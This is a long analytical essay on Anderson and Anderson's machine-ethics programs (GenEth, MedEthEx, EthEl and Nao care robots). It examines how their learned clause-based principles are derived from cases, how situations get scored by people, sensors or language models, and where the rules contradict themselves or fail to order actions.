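In the hospital case, the ethicist names two new features, keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm. GenEth adds a duty for each and gives the earlier cases a 0 on both. The new positive case, (0, 0, 2, -2, 2), already satisfies the first clause, and its reverse satisfies neither clause, so the rule stays the same. The car correctly does not intervene, but only because the rule does not yet include any objection to speeding. The passenger's condition does not affect the decision.

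The hay bale case requires a wider range of scores. The ethicist scores braking in front of the other vehicle as -2 for collision prevention and -2 for harm prevention, and scores taking control as 2 for harm prevention. GenEth then widens the range of both duties from between -1 and 1 to between -2 and 2. Differences between two actions on either duty can now run from -4 to 4, so a lower bound must be -4 to exclude none of them.

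The positive case is (1, 0, -2, 0, 4), and the old rule again gives the wrong answer. Leaving control with the driver satisfies the first clause, since it does no worse on lane keeping and better on autonomy. GenEth can exclude this by adding a bound of -3 on harm prevention, one step above the -4 of the reversed case. To cover the hay bale itself, it opens a third clause:

*lane keeping ≥ 1; or lane keeping ≥ -1, autonomy ≥ -1 and harm prevention ≥ -3; or collision prevention ≥ 1*

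Instead of the last of these clauses, the program could have chosen one requiring harm prevention ≥ 1, which would also have covered the hay bale case and excluded every negative case. The four cases give no reason to prefer either clause, but the two would lead to very different behaviour. Under the rule that the program chose, if a driver is about to hit a pedestrian, the car should leave the driver in control. Leaving the driver in control is worse on harm prevention by only 2, which the bound of -3 allows, while taking control satisfies none of the three clauses.

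### The principle from all six cases

The fast driver and the pedestrian repair this. From all six cases GenEth learned five clauses, any one of which is enough to make the first action preferable:

1. lane keeping ≥ 1
2. collision prevention ≥ 1
3. harm prevention ≥ 1
4. speed limit ≥ 1 and harm prevention ≥ -1
5. lane keeping ≥ -1, autonomy ≥ -1, speed limit ≥ -1 and harm prevention ≥ -1

| Case | Clauses that the preferable action satisfies |
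|---|---|
| Clear lane | 5 |
| Drifting | 1 |
| Hospital | 3 |
| Hay bale | 2 and 3 |
| Fast driver | 4 |
| Pedestrian | 3 |

Anderson and Anderson match the clear-lane case to clause 4 and the fast-driver case to clause 5, but these should be swapped if the clauses are numbered in their printed order. Clause 4 requires an advantage on the speed limit, which plays no part in the clear-lane case. Clause 5 excludes any action that is worse on autonomy by 2, and taking control from the fast driver is worse by that amount. The program's display probably numbered the clauses differently. The slip doesn't affect the result, since every positive case satisfies at least one clause and no reversed case satisfies any.

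The Andersons read the principle to mean that staying in lane is important, that the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and that it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. The exception for emergencies is the best part of the principle. The program derived it by comparing a speeding driver whom the car should stop with one whom it should leave alone, without anyone entering it as a rule.

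The claim about collisions has much less support. The hay bale case is the only one where the two actions differ on collision prevention, and it also has the most harm at stake. Because the hay bale case also satisfies clause 3, deleting clause 2 would leave the principle complete and consistent. The six cases therefore don't show that preventing damage to a vehicle is enough reason on its own to take control from the driver.

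Ordinary speeding is another weak point. Suppose that a driver is slightly over the limit and the ethicist scores this as 1 and -1 where the fast driver had 2 and -2. Taking control then satisfies clause 4, and leaving the driver alone satisfies nothing, so the car takes the wheel from somebody who is a little too fast. (Mild speeding was in fact a question in the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test, which compares the program's answers with those of ethicists.)

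The bound on the speed limit in clause 5 is partly responsible. It is -1, although -3 would have been enough to exclude the reversed fast-driver case. With -3, leaving the mild speeder alone would satisfy clause 5, and taking control would still satisfy clause 4. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) explain in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* that when different clauses support opposite actions, the principle gives no ethical reason to prefer either one. So the verdict on mild speeding, the most common traffic offence, depends on a number that the training cases didn't settle. An ethicist who noticed this could enter mild speeding as a seventh case, and the Andersons expect further cases to refine the principle in this way.

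### When two cases contradict each other

Refinement is most useful when two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. No rule can fit both, which is why MedEthEx couldn't learn from ethicists who disagreed. With GenEth, the Andersons use such a contradiction to improve how cases are represented. If two cases are alike in every relevant feature, comparable actions in them must be both right or both wrong. So if the opposite verdicts are both correct, the scores must omit a relevant difference. Either one case has a feature that the other lacks, or both have the same feature to different degrees and the range of possible scores is too narrow to show it.

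An early trial shows both remedies. The Andersons tested whether GenEth could rediscover a principle like MedEthEx's without being given the duties in advance. The dilemma was again whether a reminder system should notify an overseer when a patient refuses medication.

In the first case, the patient will be harmed without the medication, and the system should notify. The ethicist names harm as the relevant feature. Because harm is present in the less preferable action, GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm, scored from -1 to 1.

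In the second case, the medication would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the system should not notify. The ethicist names benefit as the relevant feature. Because the benefit is absent from the preferable action, GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit, which the ethicist rejects. It then proposes a duty to maximise benefit, but this leaves the preferable action with no advantage, and GenEth requires a preferable action to do better on at least one duty. A wider range wouldn't help when benefit is the only duty involved, so the program prompts the ethicist for another feature. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy and goes back to score it in the first case too.

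The third case has a medication that would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and here the system should notify. On the existing scale this case has the same scores as the one about comfort, with the opposite verdict. The ethicist decides that the two benefits differ in size and widens the range for benefit to between -2 and 2. GenEth can now separate the cases, and its principle, with differences in favour of the preferable action, is:

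*harm ≥ 1; or benefit ≥ 3; or harm ≥ -1, benefit ≥ -3 and autonomy ≥ -1*

(Here a positive difference on harm means that the action does better at minimising it.)

A fourth case also contradicts the one about comfort. The benefit is equally small, but the patient doesn't respond to the reminder at all, and the system should notify. The ethicist adds interaction as a feature instead of widening a range, because the benefit and the respect for autonomy are the same in both cases and only the patient's interaction with the system differs. GenEth then infers a duty to maximise interaction, which removes the contradiction.

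This improves on fixing the list in advance, because each addition resolves a contradiction between two particular cases, and anyone can look up which two. But the program only detects that something is missing, and the ethicist who decides what to add could have chosen differently. An ethicist might say that vanishing symptoms differ from slight comfort because they involve suffering, and add relief of suffering as a new feature. That would also remove the contradiction, but it would lead to different answers later.

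The trial also shows that GenEth can miss a distinction when nobody enters a case that requires it. The three clauses it learned before the case of the unresponsive patient match three of MedEthEx's four, apart from bounds that exclude nothing. The missing clause protects a fully autonomous refusal whatever the consequences. GenEth didn't learn it because no case had forced the ethicist to distinguish degrees of autonomy. The Andersons thought that a reminder system didn't need the finer scale, and perhaps it doesn't, because notifying an overseer differs from pressing a patient to change his mind. But the system would notify the overseer about a patient with settled religious objections just as it would about a confused one. To change that, an ethicist would have to enter the religious patient's case and judge that the system should not notify the overseer. That judgment would contradict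 the first case, and resolving the contradiction would require a wider range of values for autonomy.

GenEth gives the ethicist some help in finding such cases. It prompts for cases with the opposite verdict to the ones it has, cases that would contradict earlier ones, and combinations of duties that the principle doesn't yet mention. But it can't detect when different real situations have been given the same scores, and it is disputed whether enough rounds of prompting would ever recover everything relevant.

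The opposite danger is that an ethicist determined to keep a verdict can always find a feature to rescue it, since any two situations differ somehow. The protection against this is that the new feature becomes a named duty in a principle that other people can read, and it may change the answers in later cases where it looks silly. The ethicist can also give up one of the two verdicts, which makes GenEth closer to Rawls's reflective equilibrium than the Andersons' earlier routine, which kept the verdicts fixed.

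Anderson and Anderson hope that the same procedure will help where ethicists disagree. Comparing how each ethicist would enter a case shows whether they recognise different features, assign different degrees or weigh the features differently. That seems right, and it may even lead to a solution for the first two kinds of disagreement. If two ethicists agree on every score and still reach opposite verdicts, GenEth can locate their dispute but can't determine who is right, and the Andersons think that machines shouldn't make such decisions at all.

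### Cases as justification

GenEth records how its cases, features, duties and clauses are connected, and its interface shows them as a graph that links each case to its features and to the clause it satisfies. The Andersons want to use these links to justify a machine's action by finding the clause that made it preferable, then the cases behind that clause, and finally the source of the verdicts on those cases. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, call this justification by analogy. For example, the justification for a car taking control from its driver could be that doing so better respects the speed limit without causing much harm, and that ethicists had judged that it should take control in a similar case.

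A person who objects to the car's behaviour can tell whether they are disputing the scores, the clause or the ethicists' original judgement. This is not possible with most machine learning, and it is part of the reason the Andersons chose ILP. They note that support vector machines, a statistical method that can also handle complicated relations between duties, produce models with almost no explanatory power.

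Some of the analogies are poor, however. If the car takes control to prevent a scraped bumper in a car park, it does so under clause 2, but the only case that supports that clause is the hay bale case, where the driver was in serious danger.

The links also omit part of the reason for a clause. The fast driver is the only case that satisfies clause 4, so GenEth would cite that case in support. But clause 4's condition about harm comes from the hospital case. Without that condition, the clause would have the car take control from the driver who is rushing a passenger to hospital. The hospital case is linked to clause 3, which it satisfies, so following the links won't explain why clause 4 mentions harm. GenEth could fix this by recording which reversed cases each bound excludes.

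Outside accounts of GenEth tend to mention only the simpler part of the idea. For example, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, GenEth explains a decision by reporting how two options compared on the features and then citing the principle.

Liao and colleagues worked out such an explanation in detail for a robot that looks after an elderly person, with seven duties and a principle of ten clauses.

 

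In their example, the robot has reminded the patient to take a medication, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The robot can warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, or go and charge. Warning scores 1 on minimising harm and charging -1. Warning meets a clause that requires an advantage of at least 1 on that duty and allows losses on autonomy and on the robot's readiness, so the robot should give the warning. The explanation consists of that clause and the two lists of scores, much like the comparison that *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) attributes to GenEth.

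Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that the existing robot couldn't explain its choices, because much of the knowledge behind them was only implicit in its programming. Their method supplies the clause and the scores, but they leave linking the principle to its training cases for future work. A person can look up the supporting cases in GenEth's interface, but the robot acting on the principle can't yet cite them.

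## Who or what turns a real situation into scores?

In Liao and colleagues' example, the robot warns the patient because warning scores 1 on minimising harm and charging scores -1. The principle compares those scores but does not produce them. In all the Andersons' programs, someone or something has to score the situation before the learned rule can be applied, and that scoring already involves moral judgement. In MedEthEx, the scores come from a health worker's answers. In the Andersons' reminder systems, they come from a doctor's advance estimates, a clock and, later, a robot's sensors. Other researchers have since tried using language models to produce the scores.

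### MedEthEx's questionnaire

A health worker who uses MedEthEx doesn't have to know about the scores, because the program calculates them from the answers to its questionnaire and displays its advice with a justification. The questions form a finite-state machine, in which the current question and the user's answer determine the next step.

The questions about autonomy follow Beauchamp and Childress's conditions: whether the patient understands the situation, and whether the decision is constrained by external pressure, such as from family, or by something internal, such as fear. Accepting the refusal scores 2 on autonomy if the patient understands and is free of both kinds of constraint, and 1 otherwise.

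In one case, a patient refuses, for religious reasons, an antibiotic that would prevent fairly minor complications. The health worker answers that the patient understands the risk, is not being pressured, and is neither frightened nor confused. Accepting the refusal therefore scores 2 on autonomy, 3 more than trying again to change his mind. That difference is enough for MedEthEx to advise accepting it, even though some harm and some loss of benefit are likely.

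That advice depends on the answer about internal constraints. The Andersons' list of these also includes values that are likely to change over time. A belief the patient has held since childhood presumably isn't one of them, but suppose he converted three months ago, in the middle of a divorce. One health worker may think his conviction is sincere, while another thinks it is a phase. If the second records an internal constraint, accepting his decision scores only 1 on autonomy, the difference drops to 2, and MedEthEx advises trying again, even though the infection and the antibiotic are the same.

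In seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit, the advice depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. The questionnaire helps the health worker judge this by prompting them to consider money and family pressure, which a busy doctor might forget, and it shows which answer led to the advice. But the health worker still has to decide how much understanding is enough and how much fear is too much.

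Recent evidence suggests that different people would often give different scores. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two recommendations that a reasonable doctor could make. They marked each recommendation as promoting (1), violating (-1) or neutral towards (0) autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Subtracting one recommendation's numbers from the other's gives a list of differences, just as in the Andersons' programs. Eight physicians then marked the cases themselves, with two or three on each case. On average, two physicians gave the same mark only 59% of the time. The physicians agreed with the original marks 70% of the time.

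In 83% of the disagreements, one mark was neutral and the other was not, so physicians seldom took opposite views. Even these smaller disagreements matter a great deal for a rule made of thresholds. If a refusal is less than fully autonomous and the patient stands to lose no benefit, MedEthEx advises accepting it when no harm is at stake and challenging it when some harm is, so a disagreement between 0 and 1 reverses the advice. The disagreements matter less for Chandak and colleagues, who use the marks to estimate how much weight doctors and language models give each principle across all 50 cases. These dilemmas were harder than most, and physicians would probably agree more about routine refusals. But the Andersons chose their training cases because ethicists agreed on the verdicts, and people who agree on a verdict can still score the case differently.

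### EthEl's clock

EthEl has to decide when to remind a patient to take a medication and when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor, if the patient refuses or ignores the reminder. The Andersons reused the principle from MedEthEx but replaced the option of trying again to change the patient's mind with notifying the overseer. EthEl itself acts on the result, so no health worker is there to answer questions about each refusal.

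The overseer supplies the information in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, list five inputs:

- the time at which the patient should take the medication;
- the most harm that could result from not taking it;
- how long that harm would take to occur;
- the most good that the patient could expect from taking it;
- how long it would take to lose that benefit.

The program uses these to calculate how the scores change over time. As the hours pass, reminding scores higher on preventing harm and doing good, and not reminding scores lower. After the patient disregards a reminder, the scores for notifying rise and those for not notifying fall in the same way. The program reminds or notifies when the principle implies that doing so is preferable to doing nothing.

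Suppose a missed dose could do considerable harm (a score of 2) after eight hours and the scores change at a steady rate. The score for notifying rises by a quarter of a point an hour and the score for not notifying falls by the same amount, so the difference grows by half a point an hour. Under MedEthEx's bounds for a doubtful refusal, harm justifies a challenge once the difference passes 1, which happens just after two hours. If the patient would instead lose a great benefit over the same eight hours, the difference has to pass 3, which takes six hours. If the benefit is small, the difference never exceeds 2, so the system does not notify the overseer.

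That pattern is sensible, and the principle behind it was learned from cases that didn't involve timing. But the exact hours depend on assuming a steady rate. A missed dose may make no difference for six hours and then become dangerous in the next two.

More seriously, none of the five inputs concerns the patient's reasons. Anderson and Anderson assume that the patient is a competent adult. *Robot Be Good* states that the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Unlike MedEthEx's principle, neither this principle nor GenEth's principle for reminders requires the decision to be less than fully autonomous. The doctor who receives the notification can still ask for the patient's reasons and judge them then, which is tolerable as long as the doctor does ask.

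The Andersons then programmed the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find the patient, bring them the medication, talk to them and e-mail the overseer. It chose among only a few options, such as when to remind the patient again and whether to accept a refusal. As far as the Andersons knew, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. The demonstration showed that a principle learned from cases could control a physical machine, but the harm and benefit scores still depended on what the overseer had entered.

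A robot with more freedom would need other sources for its scores. Anderson and Anderson imagine EthEl doing rounds in an assisted-living facility. A resident who is deep in conversation says he will take his medication later, and the robot accepts this because only his comfort is at stake. It reminds him again later, since a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medication, and when he ignores the reminder, it tells a nurse. A doctor's estimates and a clock might be enough for these decisions. But another resident, in distress, asks for a nurse, and the robot has to score ignoring her as a violation of the duty to prevent harm. No doctor could have entered that score in advance. The robot in the story assigns it, but the story doesn't explain how, which is the difficult part.

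### Scores from a robot's sensors

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a later Nao with six possible actions. It can charge its battery, remind the patient, engage with the patient, warn the patient, notify an overseer or look for a task. Each action has a score on each of seven duties: to honour commitments, stay ready for use, minimise harm to the patient, do the patient good, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent immobility.

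The scores depend on ten perceptions: the battery is low, the battery is fully charged, a reminder is due, the robot has given a reminder, the patient has refused the medication, the patient has been immobile for a long time, the robot has engaged the patient, there has been no interaction, the robot has given a warning, and the patient has ignored the warning.

The table gives Anderson and colleagues' scores for one moment, apparently when a reminder is due. It omits harm, non-interaction and immobility, on which every action scores 0.

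| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | -1 | 1 | -1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Engage | -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Warn | -1 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| Notify | -1 | 0 | -1 | -2 |
| Seek task | -1 | -1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot uses the principle to compare the actions in pairs and sorts them from most to least preferable. If several tie for first, it may choose any of them. In this case, reminding ranks first. It does better by 2 on commitments than either charging or seeking a task, but worse by 2 than charging on readiness and worse by 2 than seeking a task on doing good. The robot then carries out the chosen action through smaller movements that have no ethical significance of their own. It sorts the actions again as circumstances change, and one version could do this about ten times a second.

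Anderson and Anderson stress that the principle selects the best action instead of only ruling out unacceptable ones. This is an advantage in a care robot, because one that only avoided forbidden actions could satisfy its rules by doing nothing.

Sorting requires the preferences to be transitive, so if notifying is preferable to warning and warning to reminding, notifying must be preferable to reminding. The form of the learned principles doesn't guarantee this. For example, a principle could have a single clause that requires a gain of at least 1 on preventing harm and allows a loss of at most 1 on autonomy. If each step from reminding to warning to notifying gains 1 on preventing harm and loses 1 on autonomy, each step satisfies the clause. But going straight from reminding to notifying loses 2 on autonomy, which violates it. With six actions there are only 15 pairs to check in each situation,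 so designers can look for such failures in advance.

The robot's sensors and clock can establish facts for the table, such as that the battery is low or that it is 10 o'clock. The designers decided that failing to remind the patient at 10 o'clock breaks a commitment, that this counts as -1 and not -2, and that notifying an overseer violates autonomy twice as much as a warning does. They made these moral judgements before the robot worked with any patient.

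Some of the judgements are puzzling. Reminding the patient scores -1 on doing good, although the medication presumably does some good, while seeking a task scores 1 before the robot has found anything useful to do. Engaging with the patient loses a point on readiness, but warning the patient doesn't. There may be good engineering reasons for these scores, but a relative couldn't find them in the principle or in its training cases, which start with the scores already assigned.

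Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, put the approach into practice with a simulated and a real robot. They expect ethicists to reach a consensus in areas like eldercare, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. That is plausible for verdicts, since hardly anyone thinks a robot should recharge while a patient lies on the floor. It is less plausible that ethicists would agree on the exact autonomy scores for warning and notifying, which the robot also needs.

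Fixing the table in advance has some advantages. The designers can take their time, other people can inspect the numbers, and a patient who irritates the staff gets the same scores as one whom everybody likes. A health worker's answers to MedEthEx's questionnaire, given at the end of a long shift, have none of these protections, but they come from someone who has met the patient.

### Language models as scorers

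A language model can take a written description of a patient, including the patient's reasons, and produce the kind of answers that a health worker enters into MedEthEx. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon et al., 2023) proposes a general version of this idea, in which a language model extracts the morally relevant features from a text and a separate model that people can inspect uses them to predict a human judgement.

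In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) built a similar system called COMETH. They collected judgements from 101 people on 300 scenarios about six kinds of action, including euthanasia, stealing and lying for self-interest. Participants could blame the person who acted, support them or stay neutral. For each kind of action, the program groups scenarios that drew a similar mix of responses. A language model then looks for yes-or-no features that scenarios in one group share and those in other groups lack. A simple model with a weight for each feature predicts which group a scenario belongs to, and so what most people would say about it. The language model proposes the features, whereas in GenEth an ethicist has to name them.

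COMETH matched the majority judgement about 60% of the time, while the same language models matched it only about 30% of the time when asked for the verdict directly. The direct verdicts are a weak comparison, because random guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. The models were also fairly weak, and direct prompting could do much better than this average, with one model's results ranging from 41% to 64% depending on the prompt. Morlat and colleagues attribute most of the variation in COMETH's results to the quality of the extracted features.

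In COMETH's worked example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The system marks "armed attacker" as one of the features present, although the scenario as printed mentions no attack and no weapon but the farmer's. About 59% of participants supported the farmer, and COMETH put the scenario in the right group, so anyone who checked only the prediction would have missed the mistake. Because the features are explicit, a person who reads them can see it at once. That is a good argument for keeping the scoring separate from the rule, although the separation helps only if somebody checks the features.

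An error like this can be decisive when the rule has strict conditions. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a system for the part of Dutch insolvency law that can undo transactions made at creditors' expense. A language model decides which legal criteria the facts satisfy, and a conventional program computes the verdict. In one of the ten court judgments tested, all three language models, when given five earlier judgments to draw on, found no proof that the debtor knew creditors would suffer. The program applied the law correctly to this wrong answer and concluded that the transaction was valid. Judging what a debtor knew is much like judging what a patient understands, since both require inferring a state of mind from incomplete evidence. MedEthEx's clauses are just as strict, so misjudging a patient's understanding could also change its conclusion.

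Language models do better on simpler scoring tasks. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for each act's moral intensity on a fixed set of levels. The resulting labels matched the median of three human ratings for 207 of 229 acts, or 90%, and were within one level for all but one of the rest. Pairs of human raters agreed with each other 89% of the time. (A median is easier to match than one person's rating, so this doesn't show that the model beats people.)

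This is far better than the 59% agreement among Chandak and colleagues' physicians, but the tasks are very different. The task in the prompt is to assign a single overall level based on severity, intent, and the number and vulnerability of the people affected. The physicians had to judge separately how each of two defensible treatments bore on each of four principles, which is closer to what the Andersons' rules require. That task was also hard to automate. Physicians who reviewed the cases produced by Chandak and colleagues' language-model pipeline revised the value marks in 36% of the final 50.

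Even a system with explicit rules may leave a difficult decision to the language model. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate moral module that picks out the relevant facts in a situation and applies rules to them to determine which kinds of action an AI system may take. In the paper's example, a patient writes to an AI therapist that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The module classifies his location as private and applies a rule that protects private data, which prevents the therapist from getting help. After a human advisor objects, the module adds a rule that the therapist should report foreseeable harm, and this rule takes priority over privacy.

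How well the new rule works depends on how well the module can tell when harm is foreseeable. This patient announces what he will do, but many people at risk don't. In the next version of the example, he also asks the therapist not to intervene. The rules support both reporting the danger and respecting his wish, but they don't resolve the conflict. The therapist's language model then chooses, and may estimate how likely the patient is to do what he announced. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations but have not yet evaluated the full system, so they have no accuracy figures to compare with COMETH's.

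A language model could probably answer MedEthEx's questions from a doctor's notes, and the doctor could catch invented facts by checking the answers against the notes. But two doctors could accept the same notes and still disagree about whether a man who converted three months ago holds a value that is likely to change.

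## What can the learned rules express, and what happens beyond the training cases?

Even if the two doctors agree on every score, the verdict still depends on how the principle combines the scores. Anderson and colleagues rejected the obvious method, a weighted sum, in which the program multiplies each score by a fixed weight for that duty and chooses the action with the higher total. They thought fixed weights could not capture how duties interact, and Anderson and Anderson later wrote that the team had proved this formally.

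### Why fixed weights fail

Let N, B and A be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. In each of the four cases from which MedEthEx learned its principle, the weighted differences in favour of the preferable action must add up to more than 0.

| Training case | Differences (N, B, A) | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal | (-4, -4, 3) | 3A > 4N + 4B |
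| False rumours | (0, -2, 2) | A > B |
| Cancer | (2, 2, -2) | N + B > A |
| Facial growth | (0, 4, -2) | 2B > A |

Multiplying the cancer requirement by 4 gives 4N + 4B > 4A. The religious refusal requires 3A > 4N + 4B, so 3A > 4A, which is possible only if A is negative. But the other two cases together give 2B > A > B, which requires A and B to be positive, so no weights fit all four cases.

The cancer patient is scored as having half as much at stake as the religious patient, in both harm and lost benefit. If the cancer patient's stakes outweigh 2 points of autonomy, the religious patient's must outweigh 4, and only 3 points support accepting the religious patient's refusal. Any weighted sum that favors trying again with the cancer patient must therefore also favor pressing the religious patient.

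So descriptions of MedEthEx as a weighted sum, such as the one by Dyoub and colleagues, can't be right, because no weighted sum could have produced even the four training verdicts.

### The proof depends on the scale

The proof depends on the exact scores. Accepting a doubtful refusal scores 1 for autonomy and accepting a fully autonomous one scores 2, but Anderson and colleagues define these levels in words that don't imply a gap of exactly one unit. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6, the difference on autonomy would be 7 instead of 3, and weights of 1.6 for nonmaleficence, 1 for beneficence and 1.5 for autonomy would reproduce MedEthEx's verdicts in all 18 cases.

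The table shows the weighted reasons for trying again. The weighted reason for accepting is 1.5 × 2 = 3 if the refusal is doubtful and 1.5 × 7 = 10.5 if it is fully autonomous.

| Harm the treatment would prevent | No benefit | Some benefit | Great benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Some | 3.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Severe | 6.4 | 8.4 | 10.4 |

Only the seven doubtful refusals that MedEthEx challenges have totals above 3. No total reaches 10.5, so the doctor accepts every fully autonomous refusal.

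Any score above 5 would work with suitable weights. A score of 4 is enough to fit the four training cases alone, for example with weights of 3, 3 and 5. The weighted sum with these values gives the same verdicts as the rival rule described earlier, which treats harm and benefit alike.

The four cases therefore rule out only fixed weights combined with evenly spaced levels. Scoring an autonomous refusal as 6 on a scale that otherwise stops at 2 does move its special status into the scoring, but scoring it as 2 was also a choice, and the impossibility result depends on that choice. The Andersons have a better practical argument for their clauses. A clause only tests whether a difference reaches a bound, so an ethicist can say that a fully autonomous refusal outweighs everything else without specifying how many times more it counts than a doubtful one, as a weighted sum would require.

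### Boxes that are open upwards

Anderson and colleagues picture each case as a point in a space with one axis for each duty. MedEthEx has three axes, and differences on each run from -4 to 4, so the space contains 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 points. Each clause sets a minimum on every axis, and the points that meet all of its minimums form a box. The principle covers every point that lies in at least one box. With only two duties, the covered region would be everything above and to the right of a staircase-shaped boundary.

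A preferable action therefore remains preferable if a difference in its favor grows, for example if it turns out to prevent more harm than the doctor thought.

Within that limit, clauses can cover any set of points that one can't leave by moving upwards. If each point in the set gets a clause whose lower bounds are the point's own coordinates, the clauses together cover exactly that set. Clauses can therefore express a threshold, a strict ranking of duties or any weighted sum with positive weights. They can also express patterns that no ranking can, such as the one in MedEthEx's 18 cases, where autonomy outweighs everything else when it favours accepting by 3, but any harm outweighs autonomy when it favours accepting by 2.

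Under principles of this form, a consideration can't count for an action in one case and against it in another. The verdict also can't depend on where on the scale a difference lies. Suppose one action would cause severe harm (-2) and the alternative would neither cause nor prevent harm (0). In a second case, one action would neither cause nor prevent harm (0) and the alternative would prevent severe harm (2). The difference is 2 in both cases, so if they are otherwise the same, the verdict must be the same. A principle therefore can't contain the rule "never cause severe harm", which many people would want a care robot to follow.

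MedEthEx largely avoids this problem because its two actions always have opposite scores for harm and benefit. The published principles compare two actions at a single moment. Anderson and Anderson hoped to extend GenEth to larger sets of actions whose scores aren't opposites. They also wanted it to account for the future, since the action that seems better now may be one the machine could do just as well later, while the other can't wait.

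### When each action is preferable to the other

A principle that is consistent with its training cases can still contradict itself on other cases. The program expands each box from its training case as far as it can without including a negative case, and boxes expanded from different cases can support opposite actions.

Suppose a patient would accept either of two treatments. The first does better on nonmaleficence by 1, and the second does better on beneficence by 3. The differences in favour of the first on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are therefore (1, -3, 0). MedEthEx's second clause requires at least -1, -3 and -1, so under that clause the first treatment is preferable to the second. Swapping the treatments gives (-1, 3, 0), which also satisfies the clause, so the second treatment is preferable to the first as well.

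MedEthEx's principle makes each action preferable to the other at 151 of the 729 points, about a fifth of the total. If one action is strictly preferable to another, the reverse can't also be true, so a principle without contradictions can cover only one of each pair of opposite points. It also can't cover the point where the two actions tie on every duty. Such a principle can therefore cover at most 364 points, but MedEthEx's covers 440.

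None of the 151 is among the 18 cases, so a health worker who uses MedEthEx as intended will never encounter one. But Anderson and colleagues planned to try the same principle on other dilemmas involving the same three duties. Many of these would set harm directly against benefit, which the original dilemma never does. Suppose two actions are equal on autonomy, one is better on nonmaleficence by 1 to 4, and the other is better on beneficence by 1 to 4. In ten of the 16 combinations, each action is preferable to the other. In the other six, only the action that avoids harm is preferable. The more beneficial action is never the only preferable one, which slightly supports Ross's ranking of the two duties. But when both differences are 4, the maximum, the principle gives no usable answer.

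GenEth's driving rule has the same fault in plausible road situations. If a driver can avoid a collision only by leaving the lane, staying in lane satisfies clause 1 and avoiding the collision satisfies clause 2. If a driver crosses the lane marking to avoid a child and the car could take control and steer back, taking control satisfies clause 1 because it does better on lane keeping, but leaving the driver in control satisfies clause 3 because it does better on preventing harm to people. Even the scraped bumper in the car park is a conflict, because taking control to prevent it satisfies clause 2, while leaving the driver alone satisfies clause 5, which has no bound on collisions.

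A simple test finds all these conflicts. It adds the bounds of two clauses duty by duty, using the bottom of the range wherever a clause sets no bound. If none of the sums is above 0, the two clauses support opposite choices for some possible pair of actions. In MedEthEx, clause 1, which protects fully autonomous refusals, never conflicts with another clause. The other three clauses all conflict with one another. In the driving rule, all ten pairs of different clauses conflict.

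### Actions that can't be put in order

One could read "preferable" as "at least as good", so that two actions that are each preferable to the other are only tied. Anderson and Anderson's own description suggests this reading, since they take GenEth's starting rule, which every pair of actions satisfies, to mean that all actions are equally preferable. The result is then not a logical contradiction, but it is still a terrible answer, because it gives the car no ethical reason to choose between sparing the child and keeping to its lane.

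Even the weaker sense doesn't support the claim that a principle puts actions in order. In 2006 Anderson and colleagues weren't sure whether the relations between duties were transitive. By 2013 Anderson and Anderson were stating that the relation a principle defines is transitive, so a system can sort its actions by it. They repeated in 2015 that a principle can define such an ordering.

The earlier example of reminding, warning and notifying used an invented clause to show that the form of a principle doesn't guarantee transitivity. MedEthEx's actual principle fails too. Suppose that a doctor has three options, one of which (force) lies outside the dilemma that MedEthEx handles:

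| Option | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient by force | 2 | 2 | -2 |
| Agree on a compromise that is neutral on every duty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept the refusal | -2 | -2 | 2 |

Comparing force with the compromise gives differences of (2, 2, -2), which satisfy clause 3, so force is preferable. Comparing the compromise with accepting gives the same differences, so the compromise is preferable. But comparing accepting with force gives (-4, -4, 4), which satisfies clause 1, so accepting is preferable to force. None of the reverse comparisons satisfies any clause, so these aren't ties. The preferences form a cycle, and if a program sorted the three options, the winner could depend on the order in which it compared them.

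MedEthEx compares only two actions, but circular preferences would matter for the care robots that Anderson and Anderson describe, which have to sort several actions.

A weighted sum can't rank actions in a circle, because each action has a single total and totals always form an order. A weighted sum would have been enough for the driving dilemmas. With weights of 6 for collision prevention, 4 for lane keeping, 3 for autonomy, 2 for the speed limit and 8 for preventing harm, the preferable action has the higher total in all six training cases, by margins of 6, 2, 18, 32, 2 and 10. These weights also leave the driver free to avoid the child.

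But the six cases hardly constrain the weights. A weight of 8 for lane keeping and 4 for preventing harm still fits all six, but now the car steers back towards the child. The training cases contain no evidence about whether it should. Conflicting clauses at least make that gap visible to anyone who checks, whereas a weighted sum gives a definite answer even without evidence. A car has to act either way, but an advisor can pass an open question to its user, so the clauses may be the better choice for an advisor.

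### The reply that principles are provisional

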